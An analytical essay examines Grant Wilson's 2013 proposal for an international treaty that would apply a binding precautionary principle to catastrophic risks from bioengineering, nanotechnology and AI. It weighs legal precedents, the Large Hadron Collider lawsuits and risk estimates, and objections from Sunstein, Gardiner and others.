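# Grant Wilson's case for a precautionary treaty on catastrophic risks from emerging technologies

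## What did Wilson propose, and which form of the precautionary principle did he choose?

Bioengineering, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI) could bring large benefits, but some researchers fear that each could also cause a global disaster. In *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* (2013), the lawyer Grant Wilson proposed that states address these risks through a single binding treaty covering all three technologies. He based the proposal on the precautionary principle, an idea from international environmental law. In its most general form, the principle holds that states may, should or must take protective measures even when scientists have not established whether an unacceptable harm will occur. Wilson's treaty depends on which verb is chosen, because the choice determines whether the law permits, recommends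 or requires those measures.

Wilson was then an associate of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a research organisation. He had studied international environmental law and, as he told the institute's director, Seth Baum, in *Meet The Team Tuesdays*, had represented small island states at the 2010 climate conference in Cancún. Many of the treaties he uses as models are environmental, which reflects that training. GCRI announced that the Virginia Environmental Law Journal had accepted the article, but references here are to the preprint that the institute hosts.

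### The risks and the three premises

Wilson takes his basic definitions from a 2008 volume edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. "Serious" is vague. Wilson repeats the editors' illustration that an event that killed 10 million people would qualify and one that killed 10,000 would not, which leaves a wide range undecided. The event must affect several parts of the Earth, but not necessarily all of it. The Spanish flu and the two World Wars are past examples.

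An existential risk is a global catastrophic risk that could cause human extinction or severely and permanently reduce the quality of human life, including for future generations. (Bostrom's own definition is based on the lost potential of intelligent life from Earth.) Wilson treats nanomaterials, the very small particles already present in paints and sunscreens, as a global catastrophic risk but not an existential one. If such particles spread through consumer goods and then proved highly toxic, the result might be a global catastrophe, but Wilson does not think it would end humanity or ruin its future for good.

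The case for a treaty has three premises. The first is that bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI pose risks of these kinds. The second is that existing international law either leaves the technologies out or does too little about them. The third is that a convention based on the precautionary principle could reduce the risks to an acceptable level. Wilson spends about two thirds of the article on the first two, which are claims about the world when he wrote. The third is a forecast about an institution that does not exist and so has no track record, and he supports it by describing how the treaty would be designed.

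For the first premise, Wilson saw an immediate danger only in bioengineering. His main example was the H5N1 bird flu virus. The natural virus had killed about 60 percent of people with reported infections, a figure that overstates its deadliness because many infections go unreported. It had killed only 346 people because it spreads poorly between people. In 2011, a laboratory in the Netherlands and another at the University of Wisconsin-Madison altered the virus so that it spread much more easily, and the Dutch team tested this on ferrets. Neither laboratory worked at the highest biosafety level, which American and European guidelines recommended but did not require. Wilson also listed earlier escapes from laboratories, including a fatal release of smallpox in 1978 and a 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease that probably came from a leaking pipe.

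This is good evidence that dangerous strains exist and that laboratories leak, but much weaker evidence of an extinction risk. Wilson's closest example is an Australian experiment that accidentally produced a mousepox virus lethal to every infected mouse, and he does not estimate how likely a comparable human disease would be.

Wilson placed the dangers of advanced nanotechnology and AI in the future. He wrote that AI was nowhere near the level that would pose a catastrophic risk, and cited Google's self-driving car and Watson, the IBM computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, as examples of progress. By late 2026, AI systems were completing software projects that take a skilled person days and had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Wilson gave a detailed legal review only to bioengineering, which he saw as the one present danger, but such a review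 would now have to include AI.

### What existing law leaves out

Three treaties touch on bioengineering, and Wilson finds a different gap in each. The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity has the most relevant wording. Article 8(g) obliges parties to "regulate, manage or control" the risks of living modified organisms, which are organisms with new genetic combinations made by modern biotechnology. Wilson argues that engineering a lethal virus in a laboratory counts as a "use" of such an organism, so the duty applies. But the convention specifies no measures, such as rules on laboratory safety, staff training or monitoring, and has no mechanism to enforce the duty.

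The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a supplement to that convention, is more detailed, but its drafters had trade in mind. Its rules on risk assessment and handling mostly concern organisms that cross a border, whereas a dangerous virus usually sits in a laboratory inside one country. If the virus escapes, the state must notify the countries it may affect, but by then the harm has begun. Each government also decides for itself which risks are acceptable. That may be tolerable for modified crops, on which the United States and Europe have long disagreed, but a government that is lenient about contagious pathogens puts all other countries at risk.

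The Biological Weapons Convention is weak because of its rules. It bans states from developing or keeping biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Vaccine research has such a justification, so the ban does not cover much of the work that worries Wilson. The convention also has no body to verify compliance. Seven years of negotiation over an inspection regime stalled after the Bush administration withdrew in 2001. In *Emerging Technologies*, a popular summary of the argument, Wilson (2012) added that the United States had ratified none of the three treaties, but it ratified the weapons convention in 1975. Its absence from the other two, which are biodiversity treaties, does weaken them.

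Wilson did not expect courts to fill the gap. Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, had asked courts in several countries to stop it, fearing it would create a black hole or convert the Earth into exotic matter. None succeeded. A US appeals court held that one plaintiff had no standing because the harm he alleged was too speculative, a test that almost any claim about an improbable catastrophe would fail. Scientists at CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, wrote almost all of the safety reports. The collider has harmed nobody, which gives the plaintiffs' fears no support, but Wilson's criticism is of the procedure, because judges declined to weigh the risk and the people who did weigh it had an interest in the answer.

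Wilson prefers a new treaty to amending the existing ones, partly because the old ones would need radical rewriting and partly because the three technologies are converging, as when engineers combine a modified protein with a nanoscale film. A single treaty could also include later technologies without a new negotiation. Above all, it would have to cover every state. Wilson gives the example of Richard Seed, an American physicist who wanted to clone a human being and threatened to do it in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned the practice.

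Besides precaution, the proposed treaty would include an international body of experts, courts able to hear claims about catastrophic risk, public participation, duties for individual scientists, laboratory safeguards and oversight of sensitive publications. Wilson thought the United Nations or the World Health Organization might host the negotiations. Wilson and Baum (2013), in *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*, considered each candidate and suggested that a new international body might be best, since the mandates of the existing ones fit the subject badly.

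### Three forms of precaution

Wilson cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's count of at least twenty definitions of the precautionary principle. He sorts them by how a provision affects a state that faces scientific uncertainty.

Under the negative form, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. Wilson's example is Article 3(3) of the 1992 UN climate convention, under which governments should not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as grounds for putting off measures against climate change. A government can still decline to act because of the expense, or without giving a reason.

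The exception form of the precautionary principle permits a state to take precautions but does not require it to. Under Article 5.7 of the World Trade Organization's agreement on sanitary measures, when "relevant scientific evidence is insufficient", a member "may provisionally adopt" measures to protect human, animal or plant health, even if they restrict trade in ways that the ordinary rules forbid.

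The affirmative form sets out what states must do. Wilson's example is CITES, the convention on international trade in endangered species. He writes that when its parties decide how strictly to protect a species and the evidence is unclear, they "shall" act "in the best interest of the conservation of the species".

Whether a precautionary rule is binding is a separate question from whether it is negative or affirmative, as Wilson's own climate example shows. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), an article on states' duties regarding AI, quotes another sentence of the same provision, Article 3(3), under which the parties "should take precautionary measures" against the causes of climate change. That sentence instructs states to act, but in soft language. Article 3(3) is therefore less purely negative than Wilson makes it, and his better complaint is about the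 word "should".

Wilson chooses an affirmative, obligatory form of the precautionary principle, with the level of precaution set internationally and applied in roughly the same way everywhere. The duties would begin once the body of experts found "reasonable grounds for concern", and the technology's proponents would then have to rebut that finding. He rejects the negative form as the basis of the treaty because it obliges no state to reduce risk, but he would keep it as a supplement to remove excuses for breaking other rules. The exception form would let each state choose its own level of protection, and he sees a use for it only if the treaty needed room within world trade law. He rejects non-binding rules because states are less likely to follow them.

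Most of this reasoning rests on the global reach of the harm. If a release in any one country can kill people in every country, everyone is only as safe as the most careless state allows, and separate national rules are not enough. This is a strong argument for a common minimum standard, but it does not show that the standard must be precautionary, since states could also agree on a uniform rule based on cost-benefit analysis. To justify precaution, Wilson also needs the claim, which he makes briefly, that humanity should not learn about risks of this size by trial and error.

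States may also disobey a rule that is obligatory. Baum's main criticism of the article was that it does not address how to get nations to comply when they have strong incentives to develop the technologies. Wilson conceded the difficulty, but answered that specific obligations work better than vague ones and that a treaty can deter violations if it has an effective system for settling disputes, as the World Trade Organization does. His reply supports precise drafting, but does not explain why the states with the most to lose would accept such a system.

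### The CITES precedent

Wilson uses CITES as evidence that states have already accepted affirmative precaution as a binding duty. He cites the passage as "Annex 4(a)" of the convention and contrasts it with the soft wording of the climate treaty. But the 1973 convention has no such annex. The words come from CITES *Resolution Conf. 9.24 (Rev. CoP16)*, a revised version of a resolution that the conference of the parties adopted in 1994. Its Annex 4 is headed "Precautionary measures".

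A treaty binds the states that ratify it, but a resolution of the treaty's conference generally binds them only if the treaty gives it that effect, even if it is worded with "shall". When the European Commission (2025) proposed new species for protection, it referred to the criteria in Article II of the convention separately from the "additional guidance" in the resolution.

The resolution still has practical weight because it guides how the parties vote on the lists of protected species, which carry legal obligations. Under Article XV of the convention, CITES (1973), the parties amend these lists by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. One of the resolution's precautionary rules is that no species may leave the lists directly from Appendix I, which covers species threatened with extinction. The parties must first move it to Appendix II and monitor the effect of trade for at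 least two intervals between conferences.

The revised resolution also requires parties to adopt measures "proportionate to the anticipated risks to the species", a limit that Wilson's quotation lacks. The preamble of an earlier text, which the UN's food agency reproduced as FAO (2001), states the duty to favour the species without that qualification. The instrument that Wilson chose as his model of firm precaution now ties the strength of a measure to the size of the risk.

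His example therefore does not show that binding affirmative precaution already exists. Wilson could have better cited Article 6 of the UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995, a treaty in its own right, which obliges states to apply the precautionary approach widely in managing fish that cross national boundaries. That example would support his general claim, though governments had long accepted international management of fisheries and have no such habit with laboratories or software.

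### Whether states already have the duty

Wilson found no adequate duty in existing treaties, so he proposed a new treaty. Druzin and colleagues, three law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argue that such a duty already exists for AI. They wrote after the Council of Europe adopted the first binding treaty on AI in May 2024 and the European Union's AI Act entered into force that August, but they find that neither directly confronts the risk of human extinction.

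Their argument has two stages. They first contend that precaution has become a general principle of international law, so it can bind states independently of any particular treaty. The principle developed in agreements on the climate, the oceans and biodiversity. It then spread to public health through conventions on chemicals and the trade agreement that Wilson cites, and an EU court extended it to health and consumer safety in general. They reason that a principle that protects human health from uncertain hazards can also protect human life from an uncertain technology. The principle usually requires a threat of "serious or irreversible damage". They think the warnings of many leading AI researchers meet that threshold, and they answer the sceptics by pointing out that precaution exists for cases in which experts disagree.

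They must also show that the principle requires states to act rather than just permitting them to. For this they rely on a 2011 opinion on seabed mining by a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The chamber connected precaution with the duty of due diligence, which requires a state to take appropriate care over activities it sponsors, and held that the duty applies where there are "plausible indications of potential risks".

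The second stage adds the right to life, partly because human rights courts and committees already hear complaints, whereas there might be no tribunal with jurisdiction over a claim based on precaution alone. Under the right to life, a state must not kill arbitrarily and must protect people against threats from others, including private companies. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, extended that duty to "reasonably foreseeable threats" and endorsed a precautionary approach to environmental harm. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to a waste site and to a reservoir close to people's homes. Druzin and colleagues infer that states must assess the dangers of AI and create a legal framework for its development, with licensing and supervision of developers.

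Both stages contain a disputed step, and their footnotes cite much of the contrary authority. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law, and the seabed chamber spoke only of a "trend" towards customary status. The principle's scope is also disputed. The WTO's Appellate Body said in 1998 that the principle still awaited authoritative formulation, at least outside environmental law, and the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst concluded in 2007 that in general international law it applied only to the environment. This is the most damaging objection for AI, because the argument depends on extending the principle from environmental harm to a dangerous technology.

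The human rights cases are uneven too. Where police failed to protect a particular person, the European Court has asked whether the authorities knew or should have known of a "real and immediate risk" to life. The cases with a looser test mostly concern familiar physical hazards. Druzin and colleagues also cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022) to show that a threat need not be imminent. The Human Rights Committee considered harm from rising seas ten to fifteen years ahead in that case, but it found no violation of the right to life. Based on these cases, a duty to investigate the dangers of AI looks easier to defend than a duty to restrict it.

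If a court accepted the whole argument, the duty would bind even states that refused to sign Wilson's treaty, which is an advantage over his plan. But what it required would be much looser. Human rights law gives each state a "margin of appreciation", or some freedom to choose how it fulfils a duty, and Druzin and colleagues leave the specific forms of regulation to others. Governments could all comply and still have different rules for the same technology, which is the patchwork Wilson wanted to prevent. Druzin and colleagues do find a duty in the principle to cooperate against irreversible threats, and states could fulfil it by negotiating common rules, but uniform standards would still have to come from an agreement like the one Wilson proposed.

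## When would states have to act, and who would have to prove what?

Every state would have to regulate or suspend a technology once the experts found "reasonable grounds for concern" that its risk exceeds an acceptable level. The restrictions would last until the person, company or state that wanted to develop or use the technology rebutted the concern. Wilson took the "reasonable grounds" standard from the European Commission's 2000 communication on the precautionary principle.

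### From concern to rebuttal

Wilson's example is a swarm of tiny robots that search for oil underground, an idea researchers were already pursuing when he wrote. If a company were building them, experts would first have to point to available data that justify concern. If the data fell short, the company could carry on without having to prove anything. The experts' burden is light, since they would not have to show that the robots would cause a disaster, or even that they probably would. Wilson included it because he doubted that states would accept widespread regulation of entirely "speculative" risks.

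If the experts made the finding, states would have to act. Their measures could range from limited controls to a ban that lasts until researchers know more. The burden of proof would also shift to the company, so inconclusive evidence would no longer let it continue, and the robots would stay under restriction.

Wilson is less clear about what would count as a rebuttal. The company might only have to show that the experts had misread the data, so that their concern was never reasonable. Or it might have to show that the robots pose no unacceptable risk of any kind, which is much harder. Wilson does not choose between these standards when he describes the trigger, but he adopts the harder one for some court cases.

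The Commission was more guarded. In its communication, it accepted that the law may put the burden of proof on producers in some cases, such as when medicines need approval before sale, but it declined to make this a general rule. It also wanted precautionary measures to be proportionate, and it wanted regulators to examine the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. Wilson adopts the Commission's trigger for precautionary action without those conditions.

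Wilson also never puts a number on acceptable risk. The trigger refers to "whatever level is deemed acceptable", and he wants public opinion to strongly influence that level. This is reasonable as politics, but a company cannot know what it has to prove until somebody sets the limit. The physicist Adrian Kent had already tried to derive one in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000), by comparing the risk of an experiment destroying the Earth with the risks that governments tolerate from radiation. He calculated that consistency with radiation policy would require a chance of catastrophe no higher than about 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> per year, even if future generations were left out of the calculation. He wanted societies to agree on such limits well before anyone proposed a risky experiment.

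### When nobody can find the probability

A numerical limit is of little use if nobody can estimate the risk. Wilson thinks this is often true of emerging technologies, however much research scientists do, and he suggests two rules for such cases.

One version of the precautionary principle, which Wilson takes from Sunstein, ignores likelihood and looks at the worst case. Experts would work out which steps could prevent an extremely bad outcome, and states would have to take those steps if the cost was modest and did not divert money from other crucial investments. His example is a requirement to build an approved failsafe into any AI that is far more intelligent than humans and has direct or indirect control over weapons. The developer would not have to prove that the AI was safe. But somebody would have to establish that the failsafe worked, and the chance that it would hold against an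 AI more capable than the people who designed it may be as hard to estimate as the original risk.

The other rule would ban or restrict a technology until scientists proved that they could keep any harm below the level of a global catastrophe. Wilson's example is a restriction on synthesising certain highly lethal viruses until experts can show that a vaccine would prevent mass death after a release. This is a sensible approach when the probability of an accident is unknown, because the proof concerns the size of the harm. If a leak could no longer kill people all over the world, nobody would need to know how often laboratories leak.

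However, the containment rule would let a ban continue no matter how much people lost by it, and the ban could also obstruct the research needed to lift it. Wilson reports that many scientists defended the H5N1 experiments as necessary for preparing a remedy in case the virus mutated naturally. If a laboratory is forbidden to make a virus until a vaccine works, it may have no way to test the vaccine. Permits for a few secure laboratories might solve this problem, and Wilson's wording would allow them.

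Wilson offers the rules as alternatives and does not say when each applies. For superintelligent AI, the choice would be between a failsafe and a ban, so it would matter a great deal who made the choice.

### Who would decide

The body of experts would include scientists, lawyers, government officials and civil society representatives from different parts of the world. It would have to include specialists in the three technologies. Wilson models it on the US Environmental Protection Agency, which writes and enforces detailed rules under broad statutes. The body could require permits, impact statements and reports from industry, set rules for laboratories, ban some technologies, and punish violators even if they had caused no harm. It would have to invite and consider public comments before major decisions that were not urgent.

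States would keep control of the treaty. The experts could draft an amendment, such as one covering a new technology, and it would bind every party if a simple majority or two thirds of them agreed. Wilson points to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, under which two thirds of the parties present and voting can tighten limits on chemicals. States could also overrule the experts' decisions, again by a simple majority or two thirds. Wilson discusses the choice of threshold only briefly, but it would affect how easily states could overturn a ban. If all 193 members of the United Nations joined, overturning one would take 97 states under a simple majority rule and 129 under a two-thirds rule. The two-thirds rule would also make it harder to overturn a decision not to regulate a dangerous technology.

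Wilson proposes settling disputes either in special "science courts" in each country or in an international court open to citizens, like the European Court of Human Rights. US federal courts often ask whether scientific evidence is testable and whether other scientists generally accept it. He argues that claims about catastrophe will usually fail both tests, because nobody can test them by experiment and few scientists expect the disaster. His domestic science courts would therefore have to consider minority opinions, even untestable ones. The proponent of any activity the experts selected would also have to establish "the lack of an unacceptable risk".

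Together, these two changes would make it much easier to stop a project. A claimant could present an untestable theory of disaster, and the proponent would lose unless it could refute it. The main safeguard would then be the judges' ability to recognise a bad theory, which is presumably why Wilson wants them to be scientifically literate.

### The Large Hadron Collider

Wilson cites the failed lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) as evidence that ordinary courts handle such claims badly. Besides black holes, the critics feared "strangelets", hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets. CERN replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time. They have already produced the equivalent of about a million LHC experiments on Earth, according to CERN's *The safety of the LHC*. The critics objected that particles made by cosmic rays pass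 through the Earth too fast to stay, whereas some made in a collider could be slow enough to remain. CERN answered that neutron stars and white dwarfs are dense enough to stop even the fast particles, and these stars still exist.

No court examined this exchange at a full hearing. Wilson reports that the European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency order in a short email without reasons. Germany's constitutional court called the feared mechanisms unsubstantiated but recommended a conference on safety. Two private individuals representing themselves sued several US agencies and CERN. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed their case, *Sancho v. U.S. Dept. of Energy* (2008), and one of them, Walter Wagner, appealed.

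To have standing, Wagner had to show an injury, a causal link between the injury and the defendants' conduct, and a likelihood that a ruling in his favour would help. Wilson concentrates on the injury, which the judges found too speculative. But the Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) gives another ground. The US government was only an observer on CERN's council and did not control the collider, and the plaintiffs had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit. So Wagner would have lost even if the judges had accepted his fear as an injury. The ruling sets no precedent, and it is better evidence of how hard it is for a national court to stop a machine run by an international organisation abroad, which supports Wilson's case for an international court.

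Wilson's complaint about self-assessment also needs some correction. CERN says independent scientists wrote its 2003 safety report. Physicists affiliated with CERN, but not working on the collider's experiments, updated it in 2008. The president of CERN's council then asked the organisation's Scientific Policy Committee for an independent opinion. The *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, from CERN, names a panel of five, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, and the full committee of 20 external scientists endorsed the conclusions. Outside physicists did check the work, as Wilson partly acknowledges in a footnote, but none had the power to stop the collider. By his account, the safety reports also did not weigh the chance of disaster against the value of running it.

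An older American collider is stronger evidence for his view. Before Brookhaven National Laboratory started its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in 2000, a group of physicists calculated upper limits on the risk of a strangelet disaster. As Kent recounts, they wrote that even a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After he criticised the remark, they withdrew it and said they would not try to decide what limit was acceptable, though they still thought the theoretical arguments alone ruled out a disaster. But Kent understood that the US government had approved the experiments partly on the basis of the original version, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to get approval again. The physicists may well have been right about the physics, but they judged poorly how much risk the public should tolerate, and Wilson wants somebody else to make that judgement.

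### Two disputed numbers

Wilson contrasts CERN's conclusion that there was no danger with two estimates of the risk of disaster, but he cites both inaccurately. He credits the astronomer Martin Rees with a figure of 1 in 50 million for the LHC, and the philosopher Toby Ord with a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000,000.

Wilson's source for Rees's figure is an Associated Press story. The Lawrence Journal-World's version, *Scientists: Atom-smasher not doomsday machine*, applies the figure to "an accelerator" without saying which. The figure matches a calculation about Brookhaven by Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* They reasoned that if such collisions could make dangerous strangelets, cosmic rays colliding in space would have made them too. Some would have ended up inside stars and destroyed them, and astronomers would see more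 stellar explosions than they do. Dar and his colleagues inferred that the chance per collision was below 10<sup>-19</sup>. Brookhaven planned about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> collisions a year, which gives a limit of 2 × 10<sup>-9</sup> per year, or 1 in 50 million over ten years.

This number is the largest risk compatible with the observations. Kent stresses that the true risk could be zero, but he still thought the bound too weak to reassure anyone. Multiplied by six billion people, it allows for an expected 120 deaths. CERN quotes Rees as saying that there is "no risk" in the LHC's collisions, so his views are weak evidence against the organisation.

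Ord's range is genuine, but it comes from a correction to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*, an article of 2008 by the magazine's science correspondent, Ronald Bailey. Ord had told him that this was his overall estimate of disaster from switching on the LHC. Wilson instead cites Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, who were making a more general point about safety arguments. A calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

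P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose that a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds a risk of one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times the report's figure. Ord and colleagues thought a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw was, if anything, optimistic, because journals would retract an estimated 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 papers under close scrutiny.

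For the LHC, Ord and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that the chance of a serious error in its safety case was only 1 in 10,000. This probably caused the confusion, because the same number is one end of Ord's range, but here it is the chance of a mistake in the argument. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths, the chance of disaster given a mistake would have to be below 0.15 percent. They saw no good reason to assume it was that low. They concluded that the safety report should not be the final word, but they did not find that the collider was dangerous.

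Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN physicist who had worked on the black hole question, objected at an Oxford conference that one could apply such reasoning to everything. Ord answered that it applied only where humanity's survival was at stake, but *Reason* reports that he could not think of another example when Bailey asked for one. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke at the same conference of probabilities below 10<sup>-40</sup>, and points out that the chance of an error in so small an estimate is far greater than the estimate itself.

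Under the burden of proof that Wilson proposes, a single argument could hardly ever be enough if the acceptable risk were anywhere near Kent's figure of 1 in 10<sup>15</sup>, because the chance of a mistake in the argument would be far greater than that. A proponent could do better with several independent arguments, since all of them would have to fail before the danger became real. For this reason, Ord and colleagues praised the black hole study that Mangano wrote with Steven Giddings. Mangano and Giddings argued that black holes would decay, that any which survived would keep an electric charge and so be harmless, and that the survival of dense stars ruled out a fast catastrophe even if both claims were wrong. Ord and colleagues also recommended that a "red team" try to demonstrate the danger while a "blue team" assessed it objectively. A treaty could require both practices, which proponents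 could carry out even if they could not prove the absence of risk.

### The burden of proof in international law

States have endorsed a reversed burden of proof before, in the World Charter for Nature, a non-binding resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982 over the opposition of the United States. Under the Charter, proponents of activities likely to pose a significant risk to nature must show that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage, and the activities should not proceed where the potential harm is not fully understood. Proponents can therefore argue from benefits, whereas the rebuttal Wilson proposes concerns only risk.

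The International Court of Justice took a different view in the 2010 *Pulp Mills* case, which concerned a mill that Uruguay had authorised on the river it shares with Argentina. Argentina argued that the precautionary approach required Uruguay to prove that the mill would cause no significant damage. The court accepted that the approach might help to interpret the two countries' treaty on the river, but held that it did not reverse the burden of proof. Argentina had to prove its own allegations, although the court expected Uruguay to cooperate by providing evidence.

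The court gave precaution more weight in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, which treated the precautionary approach as part of the due diligence states owe in preventing significant environmental harm. Scientific uncertainty therefore does not excuse delay. But a state that seeks reparation must still establish a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the wrongful act and its injury. The opinion thus supports Wilson's case on when states must act, but gives little support to his position on who must prove what. A treaty can depart from the general rule on the burden of proof, but its drafters would have to do so expressly.

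### AI developers' own thresholds

Some AI companies have voluntarily adopted a version of the reversed burden. In May 2025 the developer Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. Anthropic had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but it could not rule this out. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes several companies adding safeguards in 2025 for similar reasons.

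This resembles the second half of Wilson's procedure, since the developer takes precautions until it can rule out a dangerous capability. But the company set the threshold, ran or commissioned the tests, and decided whether the safeguards were enough. No international body had to agree before the release. Outside testers can improve the evidence, as CERN's reviewers did, without any power over the decision. A developer also has a commercial reason to conclude that its safeguards are enough, and a competitor can choose a looser threshold.

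A public statement of October 2025, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely and controllably. The proposal is close to Wilson's containment rule and, like that rule, sets no limit on cost. It would not require experts to find grounds for concern first, so developers would carry the burden of proof from the start. Broad consensus is also a demanding standard, because a large enough group of dissenting scientists could keep the prohibition in place. The statement did not name a body to decide when scientists had reached consensus, a task that Wilson's treaty would give to its experts, subject to a vote of the states.

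## How well does the proposal answer the standard objections to precaution?

Wilson's preprint has no section that rebuts critics, so readers have to infer his answers from the design of the treaty. He anticipates some objections in that design but leaves others unanswered.

### Paralysis

The best-known objection comes from Cass Sunstein, whose count of definitions Wilson cites. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Sunstein argues that strong precaution gives no guidance at all, rather than that it leads to bad policy. His strong version puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a potential risk and requires regulation even if nobody can show that serious harm is likely. But regulation and inaction also create risks, so the principle forbids both and everything in between. It seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. Sunstein attributes this to several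 habits of mind, including the tendency to dislike losses more than we like equal gains and the mistaken belief that nature is benign.

Wilson's trigger is a strong version in this sense, although experts must first have data that justify concern. The altered H5N1 virus illustrates the objection. It could escape and start a pandemic, but the research might also help prevent a natural one, so neither the laboratory nor the regulator can prove that continuing the work or stopping it is safe.

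Suppose, with invented numbers, that the experiment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a pandemic, and that an equally deadly natural pandemic has a 1 in 100 chance of occurring over the same period. If the research would prevent one natural pandemic in 20, it would remove a risk of 1 in 2,000, and a ban would be five times as dangerous as the experiment. If it would prevent only one in 1,000, it would remove a risk of 1 in 100,000, and the experiment would be ten times as dangerous as the ban. The right decision depends on comparing the risk the experiment creates with the risk it removes, which the strong principle does not require.

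Wilson's treaty would not paralyse regulators in this case, because the experts would assess only the danger of the virus and could restrict the research without asking what harm the restriction might cause. But Sunstein criticises precaution for this kind of selective attention. Wilson does discuss the benefits of all three technologies, and for sensitive publications he proposes a panel to judge whether the risk of release outweighs the benefits. He could have included the same test in the treaty's trigger for restrictions, and he gives no reason for leaving it out.

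The Wingspread statement, Sunstein's own example of a strong version of the precautionary principle, suggests how to repair the omission. A meeting of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued it in 1998. Sunstein quotes its demand that proponents carry the burden of proof, but the longer text in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* also calls for "an examination of the full range of alternatives, including no action". Regulators who have to compare alternatives can choose the least dangerous one, even if none is safe.

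The philosopher Rupert Read makes much the same reply in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*. Critics suggest that a cautious person would stay at home forever to avoid traffic. Read answers that this would not be cautious on balance, because a life without exercise is dangerous too. He does not think calculation can settle most questions about what is cautious on balance. His argument is most convincing for threats with a "relatively small upside and open-endedly large downside", which is how he sees continued greenhouse gas emissions. Research that might stop a pandemic has a large upside, so his reply supports Wilson less in the case of the virus.

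### A narrower principle for catastrophes

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) defends two narrower versions of the precautionary principle. Under the first, when regulators do not know the size and likelihood of an irreversible harm, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later, much as an investor pays for the right to buy something at a future date. Under the second, it makes sense to take special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible.

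Wilson took his worst-case rule, including its limit to measures of modest cost, from this article. That limit makes the rule like buying cheap insurance, and means it cannot justify banning a valuable technology. Cheap measures are also less likely to cause a disaster themselves, but they still could. For example, a cheap failsafe could cause a catastrophe by wrongly shutting down a country's missile defences.

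Wilson sets no such limit on the general trigger or on the containment rule, his other rule for unknown probabilities, so Sunstein's article supports only the mildest part of the scheme.

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner adapted John Rawls's conditions for when to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, care little about the gains they would give up, and find the worst outcomes of the alternatives unacceptable. Gardiner added that the threats must be realistic. Jeroen Hopster, who defends a precautionary rule for climate decisions, reports that scholars seem to agree on this requirement, though they disagree about much else.

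Wilson's worst-case rule meets most of Gardiner's conditions. It applies when nobody can determine the probability of a catastrophe, the cost limit keeps the sacrifice small, and extinction is unacceptable. But the experts would apply it "regardless of likelihood and available information", so it would cover far-fetched threats as well as realistic ones. The containment rule has a more serious problem, since it could make people give up benefits they value highly. It would meet the conditions for a lethal virus of little scientific interest, but not for one that researchers needed for a vaccine.

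Daniel Steel, whom Hopster cites as a defender of the principle's coherence, answers the paralysis objection more directly. He requires that the version of the principle used to justify a measure not also forbid it, and that regulators prefer the less costly of the measures that pass this consistency test. He calls the two requirements together proportionality. A complete ban on H5N1 research could fail the consistency test, because there may be reasonable grounds for concern that it would leave the world unprepared for a natural pandemic. If the evidence for that danger is much weaker than the evidence for leaks, the ban passes, but regulators would still have to ask whether a less costly measure would work.

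Wilson proposes several less restrictive measures. He would require the highest biosafety level for the most dangerous pathogens, train scientists to prevent releases, and have inspectors visit laboratories. These rules reduce the chance of a leak and let the research continue, so they do well on both of Steel's tests. *There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, argues that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's single principle does. If that is right, Wilson's laboratory rules may be a better foundation for a treaty than his general trigger.

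Wilson's special rules for unknown probabilities may also be based on the wrong principle. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes aversion to unknown probabilities from risk-avoidance, which gives more weight to worse outcomes even when the probabilities are known. It argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for precaution. On this view, a known 1 percent chance of extinction would also justify extra care. Wilson could adopt this view and still let probabilities count wherever scientists can estimate them, because giving the worst case extra weight does not require ignoring the other outcomes.

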